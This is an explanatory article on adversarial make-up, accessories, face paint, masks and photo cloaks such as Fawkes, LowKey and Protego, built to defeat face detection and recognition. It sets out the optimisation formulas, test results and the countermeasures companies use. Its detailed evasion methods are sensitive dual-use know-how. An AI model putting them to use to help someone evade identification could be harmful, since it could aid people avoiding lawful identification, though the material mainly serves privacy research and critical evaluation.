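The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle as a master's thesis at New York University. The name comes from the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, whose bold shapes concealed a ship's size and heading. Harvey designed it to evade the Viola-Jones face detector, which most systems of the time used. Recognition software must detect a face before it can identify it, so a look that defeats the detector also prevents recognition.

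Viola-Jones moves a window across the image at many sizes. At each position it runs a series of stages, and each stage compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside the window. As Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues explain in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), a stage with C comparisons accepts window x if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} s_i(x) > T, \qquad s_i(x) = \begin{cases} \tilde{a}_i & \text{if } f_i(x) > b_i \\ \hat{a}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

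f_i is a difference in brightness, b_i is the smallest difference that passes, and the two values of a are the points for passing and failing. Suppose a stage has three comparisons worth 1 point each, and a window needs more than 1 point to pass. The cheeks, the forehead and the bridge of the nose must each be brighter than the eyes by at least 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A bare face with eyes at 0.3 and the rest at 0.6 gets 3 points. If dark paint on the cheeks and a lock of hair over the bridge of the nose lower both areas to 0.2, the face gets 1 point and the stage rejects it. The detector then skips the remaining stages, so a disguise has to fail only one stage.

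Harvey used a genetic algorithm, which improves random candidates by selection, to find the images that Viola-Jones scored highest as faces. These images had dark eye regions, a stable nose bridge, a shadow under the nose and strong symmetry. The make-up and hair designs reversed these features. Harvey reports in *CV Dazzle* that four of the first five looks escaped all four versions of the detector in a popular software library, and the other escaped three. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* reports that its looks also worked against Facebook's photo tagger and Google's Picasa. The photographs had even, passport-style lighting, and Harvey warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the result.

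Sharif and colleagues later used gradients to attack the same detector. They replaced its yes-or-no comparisons with smooth curves and then altered portraits until the first stage rejected them. This hid 19 of 20 faces. When they added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat before altering the portraits, much smaller changes hid all 20. They tested this only on image files.

The looks did not carry over to neural networks. A neural detector learns a large number of features from photographs and combines evidence from the whole face, rather than relying on a short list of brightness comparisons that a stripe of paint could reverse. A dark cheek may therefore lower the score without ruling the face out. Harvey estimates that security systems dropped Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016, and has advised against the first five looks since then. Two looks from 2020 target neural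 networks, but *CV Dazzle* lists test results only for the first five.

HyperFace, a textile that Harvey showed in 2017, adds false faces instead of hiding the real one. It is printed with shapes that the Viola-Jones detector scores as ideal faces, so software that keeps only the highest-scoring face in a picture will pick a decoy. A system that checks every detected face would still check the real one. Harvey states in *HyperFace* that the pattern works only on Viola-Jones and doesn't make the wearer invisible to face recognition, and that it never went on sale because its value as camouflage was temporary. McCoyd and Wagner (2016) had already found in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* that such decoys can fool the detector even after being printed and photographed, although people wouldn't take them for faces.

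### Eyeglass frames that change the name

In their 2016 study, Sharif and colleagues mainly looked for a disguise that bystanders would accept as ordinary. They chose thick-rimmed glasses with a pattern printed on the front. The wearer could aim for dodging, which means being misidentified as anyone else, or impersonation, which means being misidentified as one chosen person. Impersonation is harder because only one wrong identification counts as success.

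The networks they attacked did not compare embeddings with a gallery. Each had a fixed list of people and gave every face a probability for each name. The loss for a photo x and a person c is

$$\ell(x, c) = -\log \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

where f_c(x) is the network's output for person c. The loss is low when the network favours c. To dodge, the optimiser changes the colours r of the frames to raise the loss for the wearer's own name. To impersonate a target t, it lowers the loss for t, summed over a set X of 30 to 50 photos of the wearer:

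$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell(x + r, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

The last two terms are the smoothness penalty and the non-printability score, which the KU Leuven team later reused for their patch. At each step the computer also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, to allow for glasses slipping on the face. Optimising for 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost 22 cents.

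The team confined the change to the frames because changes spread over the whole face were too faint to print reliably. When the optimiser could alter the whole face, every attack succeeded with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels out of 255, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

The team started from a 39-layer network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. It couldn't recognise anyone available to wear the glasses, so they kept its first 37 layers and trained new final layers on about 40 photos per person. This produced two networks, a small one that recognised 10 people and a large one that recognised 143. Only three members of the team, listed as A, B and C in the table, wore the glasses. The table shows the percentage of photos in which the attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's probability for the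 target exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87 | 48.48 |
| 10 people | B | 97.22 | Wearer C | 88.00 | 75.00 |
| 10 people | C | 80.00 | Clive Owen | 16.13 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
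| 143 people | B | 100 | Colin Powell | 16.22 | 0 |
| 143 people | C | 100 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

Dodging worked for everyone, but success at impersonation depended heavily on the target. A confidence threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, because the system rejects low-confidence matches.

Wearer C could not dodge the small network until the team enlarged the frames from 6 to 10 percent of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with C, the only person who wore them in its training photos. If they are right, ordinary glasses might also have made the network more likely to identify A and B as C. The physical test did not include plain frames as a control, so the researchers could not separate this effect from that of the pattern.

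The conditions were also easy. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The attacks were white-box, except those on Face++, a commercial recognition service. The team trained Face++ on the same ten people and searched for frames by submitting altered images and reading the returned scores. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but the team never printed those frames. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge Face++ in several images, which is another reason to include a control.

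### A sticker on a hat

Three years later, in *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a network that does use embeddings. It has 100 layers and was trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the embeddings of different people apart by a fixed angle. They considered this model the best public one for face recognition. Their cloak is a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a knitted hat.

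The sticker curves around the forehead, so the optimiser has to know how the paper bends. Komkov and Petiushko model it as a parabola. A point at distance x from the middle of the flat sticker moves to a sideways position x′ and a depth z = a·x′², where a sets how sharply the paper curves. Paper doesn't stretch, so the distance along the curve must still be x:

$$x = \int_0^{x'} \sqrt{1 + 4a^2t^2}\; dt$$

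With a = 0.05 per centimetre, a point 10 cm from the middle of the flat sticker ends up 8.9 cm to the side and 4.0 cm back. (The published formula swaps x and x′, which would widen the sticker.) The model then tilts the curved sticker to match the slope of the forehead. During training the curve and the tilt vary slightly, since nobody can measure them exactly on a real hat.

Next, the computer pastes the sticker onto a 600 × 600 pixel photo of the wearer and shrinks the result to the 112 × 112 pixels that the network takes. Pasting it straight onto the small image would leave artificially sharp edges, whereas a real camera image blends the sticker's border with its surroundings. The loss is the cosine similarity between the embedding of this image, e_x, and the embedding of an ordinary photo of the wearer, e_a, plus a small smoothness penalty:

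$$L = \cos(e_x, e_a) + 10^{-4} \cdot TV$$

The attack worked better when the sticker sat lower, so the wearers pulled the hat down to their eyes. Many of the stickers seem to show raised eyebrows, possibly because eyebrows are important for recognising a face.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat with a sticker optimised for their own face. For most of them, the sticker lowered the similarity to their ordinary photo by more than 0.5 compared with the hat alone, and only one person still scored above 0.2. Similarity fell least for two children under ten, who had lower scores to begin with. With the sticker, most people resembled the closest of 1,000 strangers more than their own photo. The baseline photo with the same hat controls for covering the forehead, but the study includes no scores for a hat with a random print.

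Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well as the head tilted back. They worked best when the wearer leaned forward, which showed more of the sticker. The stickers lowered similarity less on other public models than on the model used to design them.

### When a fall in similarity is enough

Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate, because whether the wearer escapes recognition depends on the operator's threshold. For ArcFace they cite thresholds from 0.328, which wrongly accepts one stranger in ten, to 0.823, which accepts one in a thousand. The invented example below shows the same person in a plain hat and in each of two cloaks, compared with a gallery in which the most similar stranger scores 0.22.

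| | Similarity to own photo | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.60 | Ranked list, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hat | 0.68 | Identified | Identified | First |
| Weak cloak | 0.45 | Identified | No match | First |
| Strong cloak | 0.12 | No match | No match | Behind at least one stranger |

The AdvHat stickers mostly behaved like the strong cloak, though only against the model they were made for.

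### Printed masks and natural make-up

Glasses and hats cover little of the face, but during the COVID-19 pandemic people could wear face masks, which cover much more, without attracting suspicion. In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), researchers optimised a single pattern for all wearers, using 500 photos of 100 people and a 3D face model to place the mask. They printed the pattern on fabric and paper and tested it with 30 volunteers, who walked down a corridor past a security camera.

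The system used the same ArcFace model that the team had optimised the mask against. At its threshold, it wrongly accepted 1 percent of strangers. To prepare it for masked faces, its gallery also included versions of each photo with an ordinary mask drawn on. The table shows how often the system recognised the right person, as a share of the frames with a detected face.

| Worn on the face | Recognised (% of frames) |
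|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83 |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04 |
| Random pattern | 54.76 |
| Printed lower half of a man's face | 30.85 |
| Printed lower half of a woman's face | 28.36 |
| Adversarial pattern, fabric | 5.72 |
| Adversarial pattern, paper | 4.61 |

Covering the mouth and nose lowered the recognition rate by about 20 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern lowered it by another 47. The system named someone only after recognising them in 7 of 10 successive frames. Under that rule, the fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 volunteers, while no control mask hid more than 5. The team also found a simple defence, in which software drew a plain blue mask over the adversarial one before recognition. This raised the rate from 5.72 to 57.3 percent, slightly above the rate for a real blue mask.

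Make-up stays on when an official asks a person to remove a hat or a mask. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) used the FaceNet model to find the parts of each face that mattered most for recognition. They kept adding ordinary make-up to those parts with a photo-editing tool until FaceNet failed to recognise the picture. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the faces of the 20 volunteers. The volunteers walked past two corridor cameras running an ArcFace model, which the team had not used to design the make-up.

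ArcFace identified the volunteers in 1.22 percent of frames with a detected face when they wore adversarial make-up, compared with 33.73 percent when they wore random make-up and 47.57 percent when they wore none. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers between two models. But the cameras recorded 10 frames a second, so ArcFace was still correct in one frame in every 82, or about once every eight seconds. A system that raises an alarm on a single match could still catch someone who lingers in view.

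Designers have tried many other accessories. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a medical bandage with an optimised size and position, and masks optimised to look realistic while making face recognition identify the wearer as someone else.

### Tests on current models

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face paint on ten recognition models in *Adversarial Camouflage*. They wanted a pattern that anyone could paint on, so they limited the design to stripes or chevrons. The optimiser could change only the width, angle and colours to find one pattern for all faces that would lower the similarity between painted and unpainted photos.

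The team tested the patterns first by blending them into photos and then by using the image generator GPT-5.2 to paint them on. In the generated images the best pattern cut average accuracy across the ten models to 26 percent. They then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos from two distances, with the head in five positions. The table shows how accurately, in percent, some of the models recognised photos of the same person.

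| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 photos | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA photos | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| ResNet, 100 layers | 100 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100 | 97.1 | 90.7 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Mean of all ten models | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 |

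On average, random paint lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and optimising the pattern lowered it by a further 14.7. Most of the drop came from the weaker models. The larger ResNet and the transformers still recognised the volunteers more than 90 percent of the time, so the simulation greatly overstated the effect. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, and the team took all of each person's photos on the same day, which makes recognition easier. Paint might lower accuracy more in poor street footage, but the team did not test this.

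Guetta and colleagues designed their make-up using FaceNet, which was the easiest model to mislead in this comparison. In 2021 they tested it against a 100-layer ArcFace network like the one that lost only 5 points here. The two results are compatible because a make-up artist fitted each 2021 design to one person, while the stripes were the same for everyone. The cameras in 2021 also recognized bare faces poorly.

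Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about its model. The user holds a phone near the mouth, displaying a patch optimised for that user's face on three public models. Using a screen avoids having to print colours accurately. Five volunteers each tried five patches, five times per patch.

The best version made the camera return the wrong identity in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 24 to 28 percent for three earlier methods shown on the same phone. That version used the smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the rate was 48 percent, although the team argues that patches on a screen do not need it. A phone in front of the mouth also hides part of the face. The paper reports that the camera still recognised people who held up a blank or random screen, but gives no rates for those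 controls.

The same patches had a smaller effect on Face++. With the best one, the similarity score was 0.755, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier methods. The study does not report whether any of these scores would count as a failed match.

### Airport gates, phones and police searches

None of these studies took place at a passport gate. Dodging is of little use there, because an officer will probably check a traveller who doesn't match the passport photo. Someone using another person's passport would need impersonation, and the only evidence for that in these studies comes from three people in printed glasses, tested against networks whose weights the attackers had. Guetta and colleagues point out that airports often ask travellers to take off hats and glasses. Dodging could help against cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, the setup they imitated in their corridor.

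Many access-control systems use near-infrared cameras, and a pattern that depends on colour may look quite different in their images. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) presents attacks designed specifically for these cameras. It notes that many people expected near-infrared cameras to be harder to fool, because their images vary less than colour ones.

The evidence on phones is anecdotal. Several of the painted volunteers in the 2026 test told Borsukiewicz and colleagues that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID, Apple's face recognition, which also measures the depth of the face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues do not report how many tried or whether the random pattern had the same effect. They suspect that Face ID has a strict threshold, which would make it easier to push a genuine user's score below it. The volunteers' reports do not show that anyone could unlock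 another person's phone. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also describe AT3D, a 3D-printed textured mesh that can get past both recognition and anti-spoofing checks but must fit the face precisely.

No study has directly tested any of these cloaks in police searches of large galleries. The largest comparison, in AdvHat, used 1,000 strangers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect face paint to work better in a search of a billion people, because more strangers will resemble the wearer by chance. That is plausible for a cloak that greatly lowers similarity, since each extra stranger can push the right name further down the list. But an investigator can search again with another frame or another camera's picture, in which the person may not be wearing the hat or mask.

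## Altered photos that mislead face recognition

A photo cloak is applied once, before the owner posts the picture, whereas glasses, masks and make-up work only while worn. Companies that sell face recognition often fill their galleries with pictures copied from the web. If the cloaked copies produce misleading embeddings, the system should later fail to recognise the same person in an ordinary photo, such as one from a street camera.

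### Where a person can interfere

*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) surveys about 30 tools against face recognition and sorts them by the stage of recognition they disrupt. The team works in the University of Chicago lab that released Fawkes, the best-known photo cloak.

| Stage | What a person can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting photos | Post fewer photos, or rely on websites to block mass copying | Cameras and other people keep taking new ones |
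| Finding and cropping the face | Defeat the face detector, or replace the face with a synthetic one | Odd clothing, or a picture that no longer looks like its owner |
| Training the embedding network | Post photos that spoil the training | One person supplies too few of the millions of photos |
| Building the gallery | Post photos with misleading embeddings | Unaltered photos are already online |
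| Matching a new photo | Wear an accessory, or alter the new photo | The person has to do it every time |

Photo cloaks can act at any of the last three stages. Fawkes and its main rival, LowKey, act on the gallery. One person can use them without help from a website or other users, but they cannot affect a gallery of official pictures. According to the survey, the FBI's database covers nearly 200 million US residents, largely because many states gave the agency access to driving-licence photos.

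### How Fawkes alters a photo

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, assume that a company takes a ready-made embedding network and uses the photos it has collected to train one extra layer on top. This layer divides the space of embeddings into regions and attaches a name to each. If all the collected photos of Alice have embeddings far from those of her real face, the layer attaches her name to the wrong region.

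The software first chooses a person whose face gives very different embeddings from Alice's. It draws several candidates from a public dataset and averages each one's embeddings. It then measures how far each average lies from the nearest of Alice's photos and picks the candidate with the largest distance. Next it pairs each of Alice's photos x with a random photo x_T of that target person and searches for a small change δ:

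$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x \oplus \delta)\big) + \lambda \, \max\big(|\delta| - \rho,\; 0\big)$$

Φ is the embedding network, and x ⊕ δ is the altered photo. The first term moves the altered photo's embedding towards the target's. The second penalizes visible change, measured by the structural dissimilarity index (DSSIM), which compares light and dark patterns in small windows of two pictures and gives 0 for identical ones. The team set the limit ρ at 0.007, so a change of 0.006 adds no penalty and a change of 0.009 adds a penalty of 0.002λ.

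Using a target gives the optimiser a direction to search in. Pushing each embedding as far as possible from the original could instead produce extreme embeddings that would stand out in the company's data. Each photo gets its own pattern, which makes the cloak harder to detect and remove.

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows why the model then misidentifies the person. Alice's real photos lie near (8, 0), and the cloaked ones used for training lie near (1, 7). The model labels a new face with the name whose training photos are closest. A street photo of Alice at (8, 0) is 9.9 away from her cloaked photos and 3.2 away from Beth's, at (5, 1), so the model labels it Beth. If the only other person were Carl, at (0, −9), his photos would be 12.0 away and the model would still label it Alice.

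The cloak therefore needs a model that can recognize enough people. In the team's tests, it protected the user 68 percent of the time when the model could recognize two people and more than 99 percent when the model could recognize more than six. The target person doesn't have to be among them. But someone like Beth may be, and the survey lists the risk to other people as a drawback of every tool that works by misidentification.

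### Protection rates and commercial services

Shan and colleagues define the protection rate as the share of new, unaltered photos of the user that the model misidentifies. They trained four embedding networks from two designs and two large face datasets. When the user and the company used the same network, the protection rate was 100 percent at any limit above 0.005.

A company with a different network is harder to mislead, because a cloak that moves an embedding a long way in one network may barely move it in another. The team therefore computed the cloak on a network that had gone through adversarial training, the method described earlier for person detectors. Such a network reacts less to small changes, so the optimiser has to find changes that also affect other networks. With these cloaks, protection was between 95 and 100 percent for every pair of networks, and 100 percent when the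 company trained a network from scratch.

Blurring the collected photos or adding noise left protection at 98 percent or more and made the model worse at recognising everybody else. Protection fell to 64 percent when the company had a much more robust network than the user. Raising the limit on visible change above 0.01 restored protection to 100 percent, but users can do that only for photos they have not yet posted.

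The team then uploaded 50 photos of one member to each of three commercial services and tested each service on 32 other, uncloaked photos of the same person. The table gives the protection rate in percent.

| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary network | Cloak from a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

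The ordinary cloak ranged from complete success to complete failure depending on the service, which a user cannot check. The 100 percent figures in the last column are based on one face.

### When unaltered photos are also available

Friends, employers and newspapers also post photos of the user, who cannot cloak them. When more than 15 percent of the user's photos in the training set were unaltered, protection fell below 39 percent, even though the user and the company had the same network.

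Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account under another name. The user fills it with pictures of a different face, altered so that their embeddings match those of the user's real face. The model then has similar embeddings under two names and often returns the wrong one. With the second account, protection stayed above 87 percent as long as less than 31 percent of the user's photos were unaltered. This result assumes that the user knows which network the company runs. When the team optimised the second account's pictures on four possible networks at once, average protection fell to just above 65 percent.

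### LowKey and the gallery

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, argue that Fawkes is designed to mislead the wrong kind of system. Large face recognition systems compute the embeddings in their gallery with a fixed network, without training on each person they have to recognise. An altered photo therefore can't mislead them through training, so its own embedding has to lie far from that of the real face.

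LowKey has no target person. Apart from a scaling factor for each network, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(x')) \rVert^2 + \lVert f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(G(x'))) \rVert^2 \Big) - \alpha \, \text{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

x is the original photo and x′ the altered one. A finds the face, aligns it and shrinks it to 112 × 112 pixels, as a real system would. The sum runs over four embedding networks f_i, each with 152 layers, which differ in design and training method. G blurs the altered photo, so the second distance rewards changes that survive smoothing. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing their features in an image-classification network. Fawkes sets a limit on visible change, while LowKey puts a price on it, so the size of the change varies from photo to photo.

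The team tested both tools on FaceScrub, a set of photos of 530 celebrities, and protected the gallery photos of 100 of them. For the Amazon test, they added a million photos of other people to the gallery. The table shows the percentage of new photos of protected people that each service recognised.

| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
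| Amazon, top 50 matches | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

LowKey nearly eliminated recognition on both services, while Fawkes made almost no difference to an investigator who looks through 50 candidates. Shan and colleagues had reported that Fawkes gave full protection on the same two services. The gap is probably due in part to how the tests counted matches. Amazon's service reports a match only above a similarity threshold, whereas the LowKey test ranked the gallery. Ranking is harder to escape, as the earlier example of the weak cloak showed. The LowKey test also came out before a major update to Fawkes in April 2021.

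LowKey did less well on large photos. In a test with full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon's top 50 matches still included the right person in 32.5 percent of searches at the strongest setting. Each person had about 17 gallery photos. With only five each, the figure fell to 11 percent, so posting fewer pictures also helped protect people.

Both tools leave visible marks on photos. Cherepanova and colleagues report that LowKey puts spots on the skin and that Fawkes can add lines on the nose or something like a moustache. When they made LowKey's changes fainter by raising the penalty α from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's top-50 rate on the main test rose from 2.4 to 17.2 percent.

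### Why the company has the last move

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues raised the main objection to both tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (June 2021). Once a company has copied a posted photo, the photo's owner can no longer alter that copy, but the company can choose any recognition model, now or in ten years. A photo cloak therefore has to mislead every future model for as long as the face stays recognisable. Someone wearing patterned glasses, by contrast, faces a model that is already installed and can change the pattern when it stops working.

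Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for a company to exploit this, again with the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub. In each run, one celebrity had cloaked all of their own gallery photos, and the system labeled each new photo with the name attached to the nearest gallery embedding. They averaged the results across 20 such celebrities.

### Training on the tool's own output

A cloaking tool must be publicly available for people to use it, so face recognition companies can use it too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photos of up to 265 celebrities, then trained an embedding network called WebFace to assign the cloaked and original versions of each photo to the same person. They tested the network on celebrities outside that group.

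Before this training, WebFace misidentified 55 to 77 percent of the new photos of protected people, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people. Afterwards the error rate was 5 to 8 percent for everyone, protected or not, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper. Adversarial training is easier against cloaked photos than against clothing, because a photo's owner can't alter copies that have already been taken, while a shirt designer can respond to the new model.

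The company could also detect the cloaked photos and discard them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of 25 people, and it found 99.8 percent of the cloaked pictures of 20 other people, with almost no false alarms. A classifier trained only on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey ones almost as well, but one trained on LowKey pictures found just 44 percent of the Fawkes ones. The police could also use such a classifier to single out people who cloak their photos.

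Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention that a tool might get around the first problem by adding secret randomness for each user, so that training a network on one person's cloaks would not help it recognize another person's cloaked photos. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and it would not help against a company that waits for a better model.

### Waiting for a better model

A company that knows nothing about cloaks can keep the photos and run them through each new network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried this with seven networks.

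| Tool | Released | Misled | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, the network its designers used | The other six |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the conventional face networks, including MagFace | An adapted version of CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | The older face networks, with 100 percent error on the one it targeted | MagFace and the adapted CLIP |

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a copy further on faces, which made it accurate but vulnerable, and then averaged its weights with the original ones, 60 to 40. The combined model recognised 92 percent of photos correctly, compared with 84 percent of the photos of LowKey users. LowKey doubled the error rate, but the model still recognised most of its users' photos.

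These results are weaker evidence that cloaks lose their effect over time than they first appear. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The cloaks failed on unfamiliar networks, whether or not those networks were newer. The 60 to 40 mix also seems to have been chosen after seeing the LowKey results, which a company unaware of LowKey could not do.

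In a separate experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues directly tested whether altered pictures still mislead newer classifiers. They altered pictures of everyday objects to mislead four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier, which cut the accuracy of the four as a group from 93 percent to 0. They then gave the same pictures to later classifiers. A picture counts as correctly classified if the right label is among the classifier's first five.

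| Classifier | Date | Ordinary pictures (%) | Altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 93 | 36 |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 95 | 58 |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 98 | 79 |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 97 | 86 |

The decline was uneven, and several classifiers from 2019 and 2020 did worse than the 2018 one in the table. But most of the effect disappeared over five years, even though no one had trained the later classifiers on these pictures. The changes were also larger than a photo cloak normally allows, at up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

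A company might hesitate to adopt a robust network that is slightly less accurate on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore ran MagFace first and used a robust network only when MagFace had no confident match. This combination resisted the cloaks and was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. Fewer than 2 percent of ordinary photos needed both networks, so a company could recognise the few people who cloak their photos with little extra computation.

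### Photos that are already online

Updating Fawkes does not help with photos that a company already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, then tested them on a network that version 1.0 defeats completely. The error rate was 6 percent, because the version 0.3 cloaks had no effect on that network and those photos worked as ordinary gallery photos.

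A single good unaltered picture can also defeat the protection, because the system returns the nearest gallery photo. Protection fell more gradually in Shan and colleagues' tests, since their model learned from all of a person's photos together. A company can also restrict its gallery to pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. Such pictures stay useful for years because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. They conclude that most people lost the chance to protect themselves long ago, and that only legislation can restrict this use of face recognition.

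They also think the tools can do harm, because people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline may post them if they trust the cloak. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* still explains how to install it.

### How the designers have replied

The objection is that improving cloaks to keep up with recognition protects only the photos people have yet to post. The designers had anticipated part of this. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof and that a later workaround could expose photos already posted, though they also expected cloaks to improve as recognition did. Ben Zhao, a member of the Fawkes team, told UChicago CS that year that there could be short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. In 2021 Emily Wenger described a "cat-and-mouse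 arms race" with Microsoft's service, the University of Chicago reported. Cherepanova and colleagues warned that specially built robust systems might get around LowKey.

The closest thing to a reply from the Fawkes group is the survey, published six months after the objection, in which Wenger and colleagues largely concede the point. They found that no existing tool gives lasting protection, and they accept that a company that keeps adapting may always beat cloaks aimed at the gallery. They still consider this kind of cloak promising, arguing that adding protected photos year after year can slowly disguise a person's true features. That could work on a model that averages over all of someone's photos, but it would not work on a system that returns the single nearest photo, or on a company that uses only old pictures.

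The survey recommends two ways forward. Designers could look for cloaks with a mathematical guarantee, like the certified defences for detectors, or stop relying on small changes that mislead a network. Websites have so far left protection to their users, but they could block mass copying, cloak every picture of a person, including those that friends post, and trace stolen photos.

The remaining argument for cloaks is that they add cost and delay. The Chicago team hoped that cloaks would make recognition without consent harder and more expensive. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* agrees with Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that law is the long-term answer, but argues that legislation is slow and that a technical stopgap would help in the meantime. A delay has some value against a stalker who uses a public search site this year, but much less against a company that stores every picture, because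 the inexpensive two-network system works on all the photos the company has kept.

### Chameleon and Protego

Newer photo cloaks fix faults in Fawkes and LowKey. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) describes Chameleon, which computes one mask per person from a few photos. A phone can then apply the mask to any new picture almost instantly. By comparison, LowKey took 32 seconds per photo and Fawkes took 54 in Cherepanova and colleagues' test, both on a graphics card. Chameleon computes the mask on a group of networks chosen to differ from each other, so that the mask also works on unknown networks.

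A varied group of networks makes transfer more likely, but it can include only networks that exist when the user makes the mask. LowKey used a group of four and still failed against the adapted CLIP. Reusing one mask across photos may also create a risk that Fawkes avoided by giving each photo its own pattern. Anyone who obtained one photo both with and without the mask could probably estimate the mask and subtract it from the user's other photos.

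*Protego* (2025) deals with searches that start from a cloaked photo. Fawkes moves all of Alice's photos towards the same target person, so her cloaked photos still resemble each other, and someone who finds one can use it to search for the others. Protego adds a loss term that pushes one person's cloaked photos towards different embeddings. It also fits the cloak to the three-dimensional shape of the face, so the cloak suits any pose or expression.

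| Version | Recall of the search (%) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.68 |
| Protego without the term that separates the photos | 78.52 |
| Protego without the 3D design | 20.51 |
| Full method | 18.09 |

Recall here is the share of a person's photos that the search finds. Without the separating term, the search found more of the altered photos than it would have with no protection, presumably because the cloaks gave the photos a shared feature that helped match them. The 3D design contributed only about 2 points, though it also made the altered photos look more natural.

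Protego's separating term does not stop a company from adapting its network after users post their photos. If the company can run the tool, it can produce pairs of protected and unprotected faces and train a network to give both the same embedding, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. The embeddings of the protected photos may start far apart, but this training pulls each one back towards the embedding of its original. A network released after the user has posted the photos poses the same problem for Protego as for Fawkes.

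Later methods include AdvCloak, which customises the cloak, and one that edits the emotion in a face, both cited in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective changes to images. Any method that alters a picture before posting has to pass the same test. Its cloaked photos, left unchanged, must still mislead networks released afterwards and one trained on the tool's own output. Photos that people cloaked with Fawkes in 2020 could already be used for such a test against the recognition models of 2026.

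## The noRecognition project and clothing on sale

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, presented noRecognition at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. The project generates patterns meant to stop camera software from detecting people and prints them on clothes. By early September more than a thousand people had pledged money for the clothes. Other sellers have offered similar garments for years. Buyers have much less evidence about how well these clothes work than the academic papers provide for their designs. That evidence consists of a few simulated rates, several demonstrations and one hands-on product test.

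### Breeding patterns by trial and error

Swearingen worked on the project from home for about a year. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), he copied detection models from real cameras and first tried shirts printed with text or dozens of human faces. Neither worked, and he moved on to dense geometric noise. False faces had worked for HyperFace, but only against the much older Viola-Jones detector.

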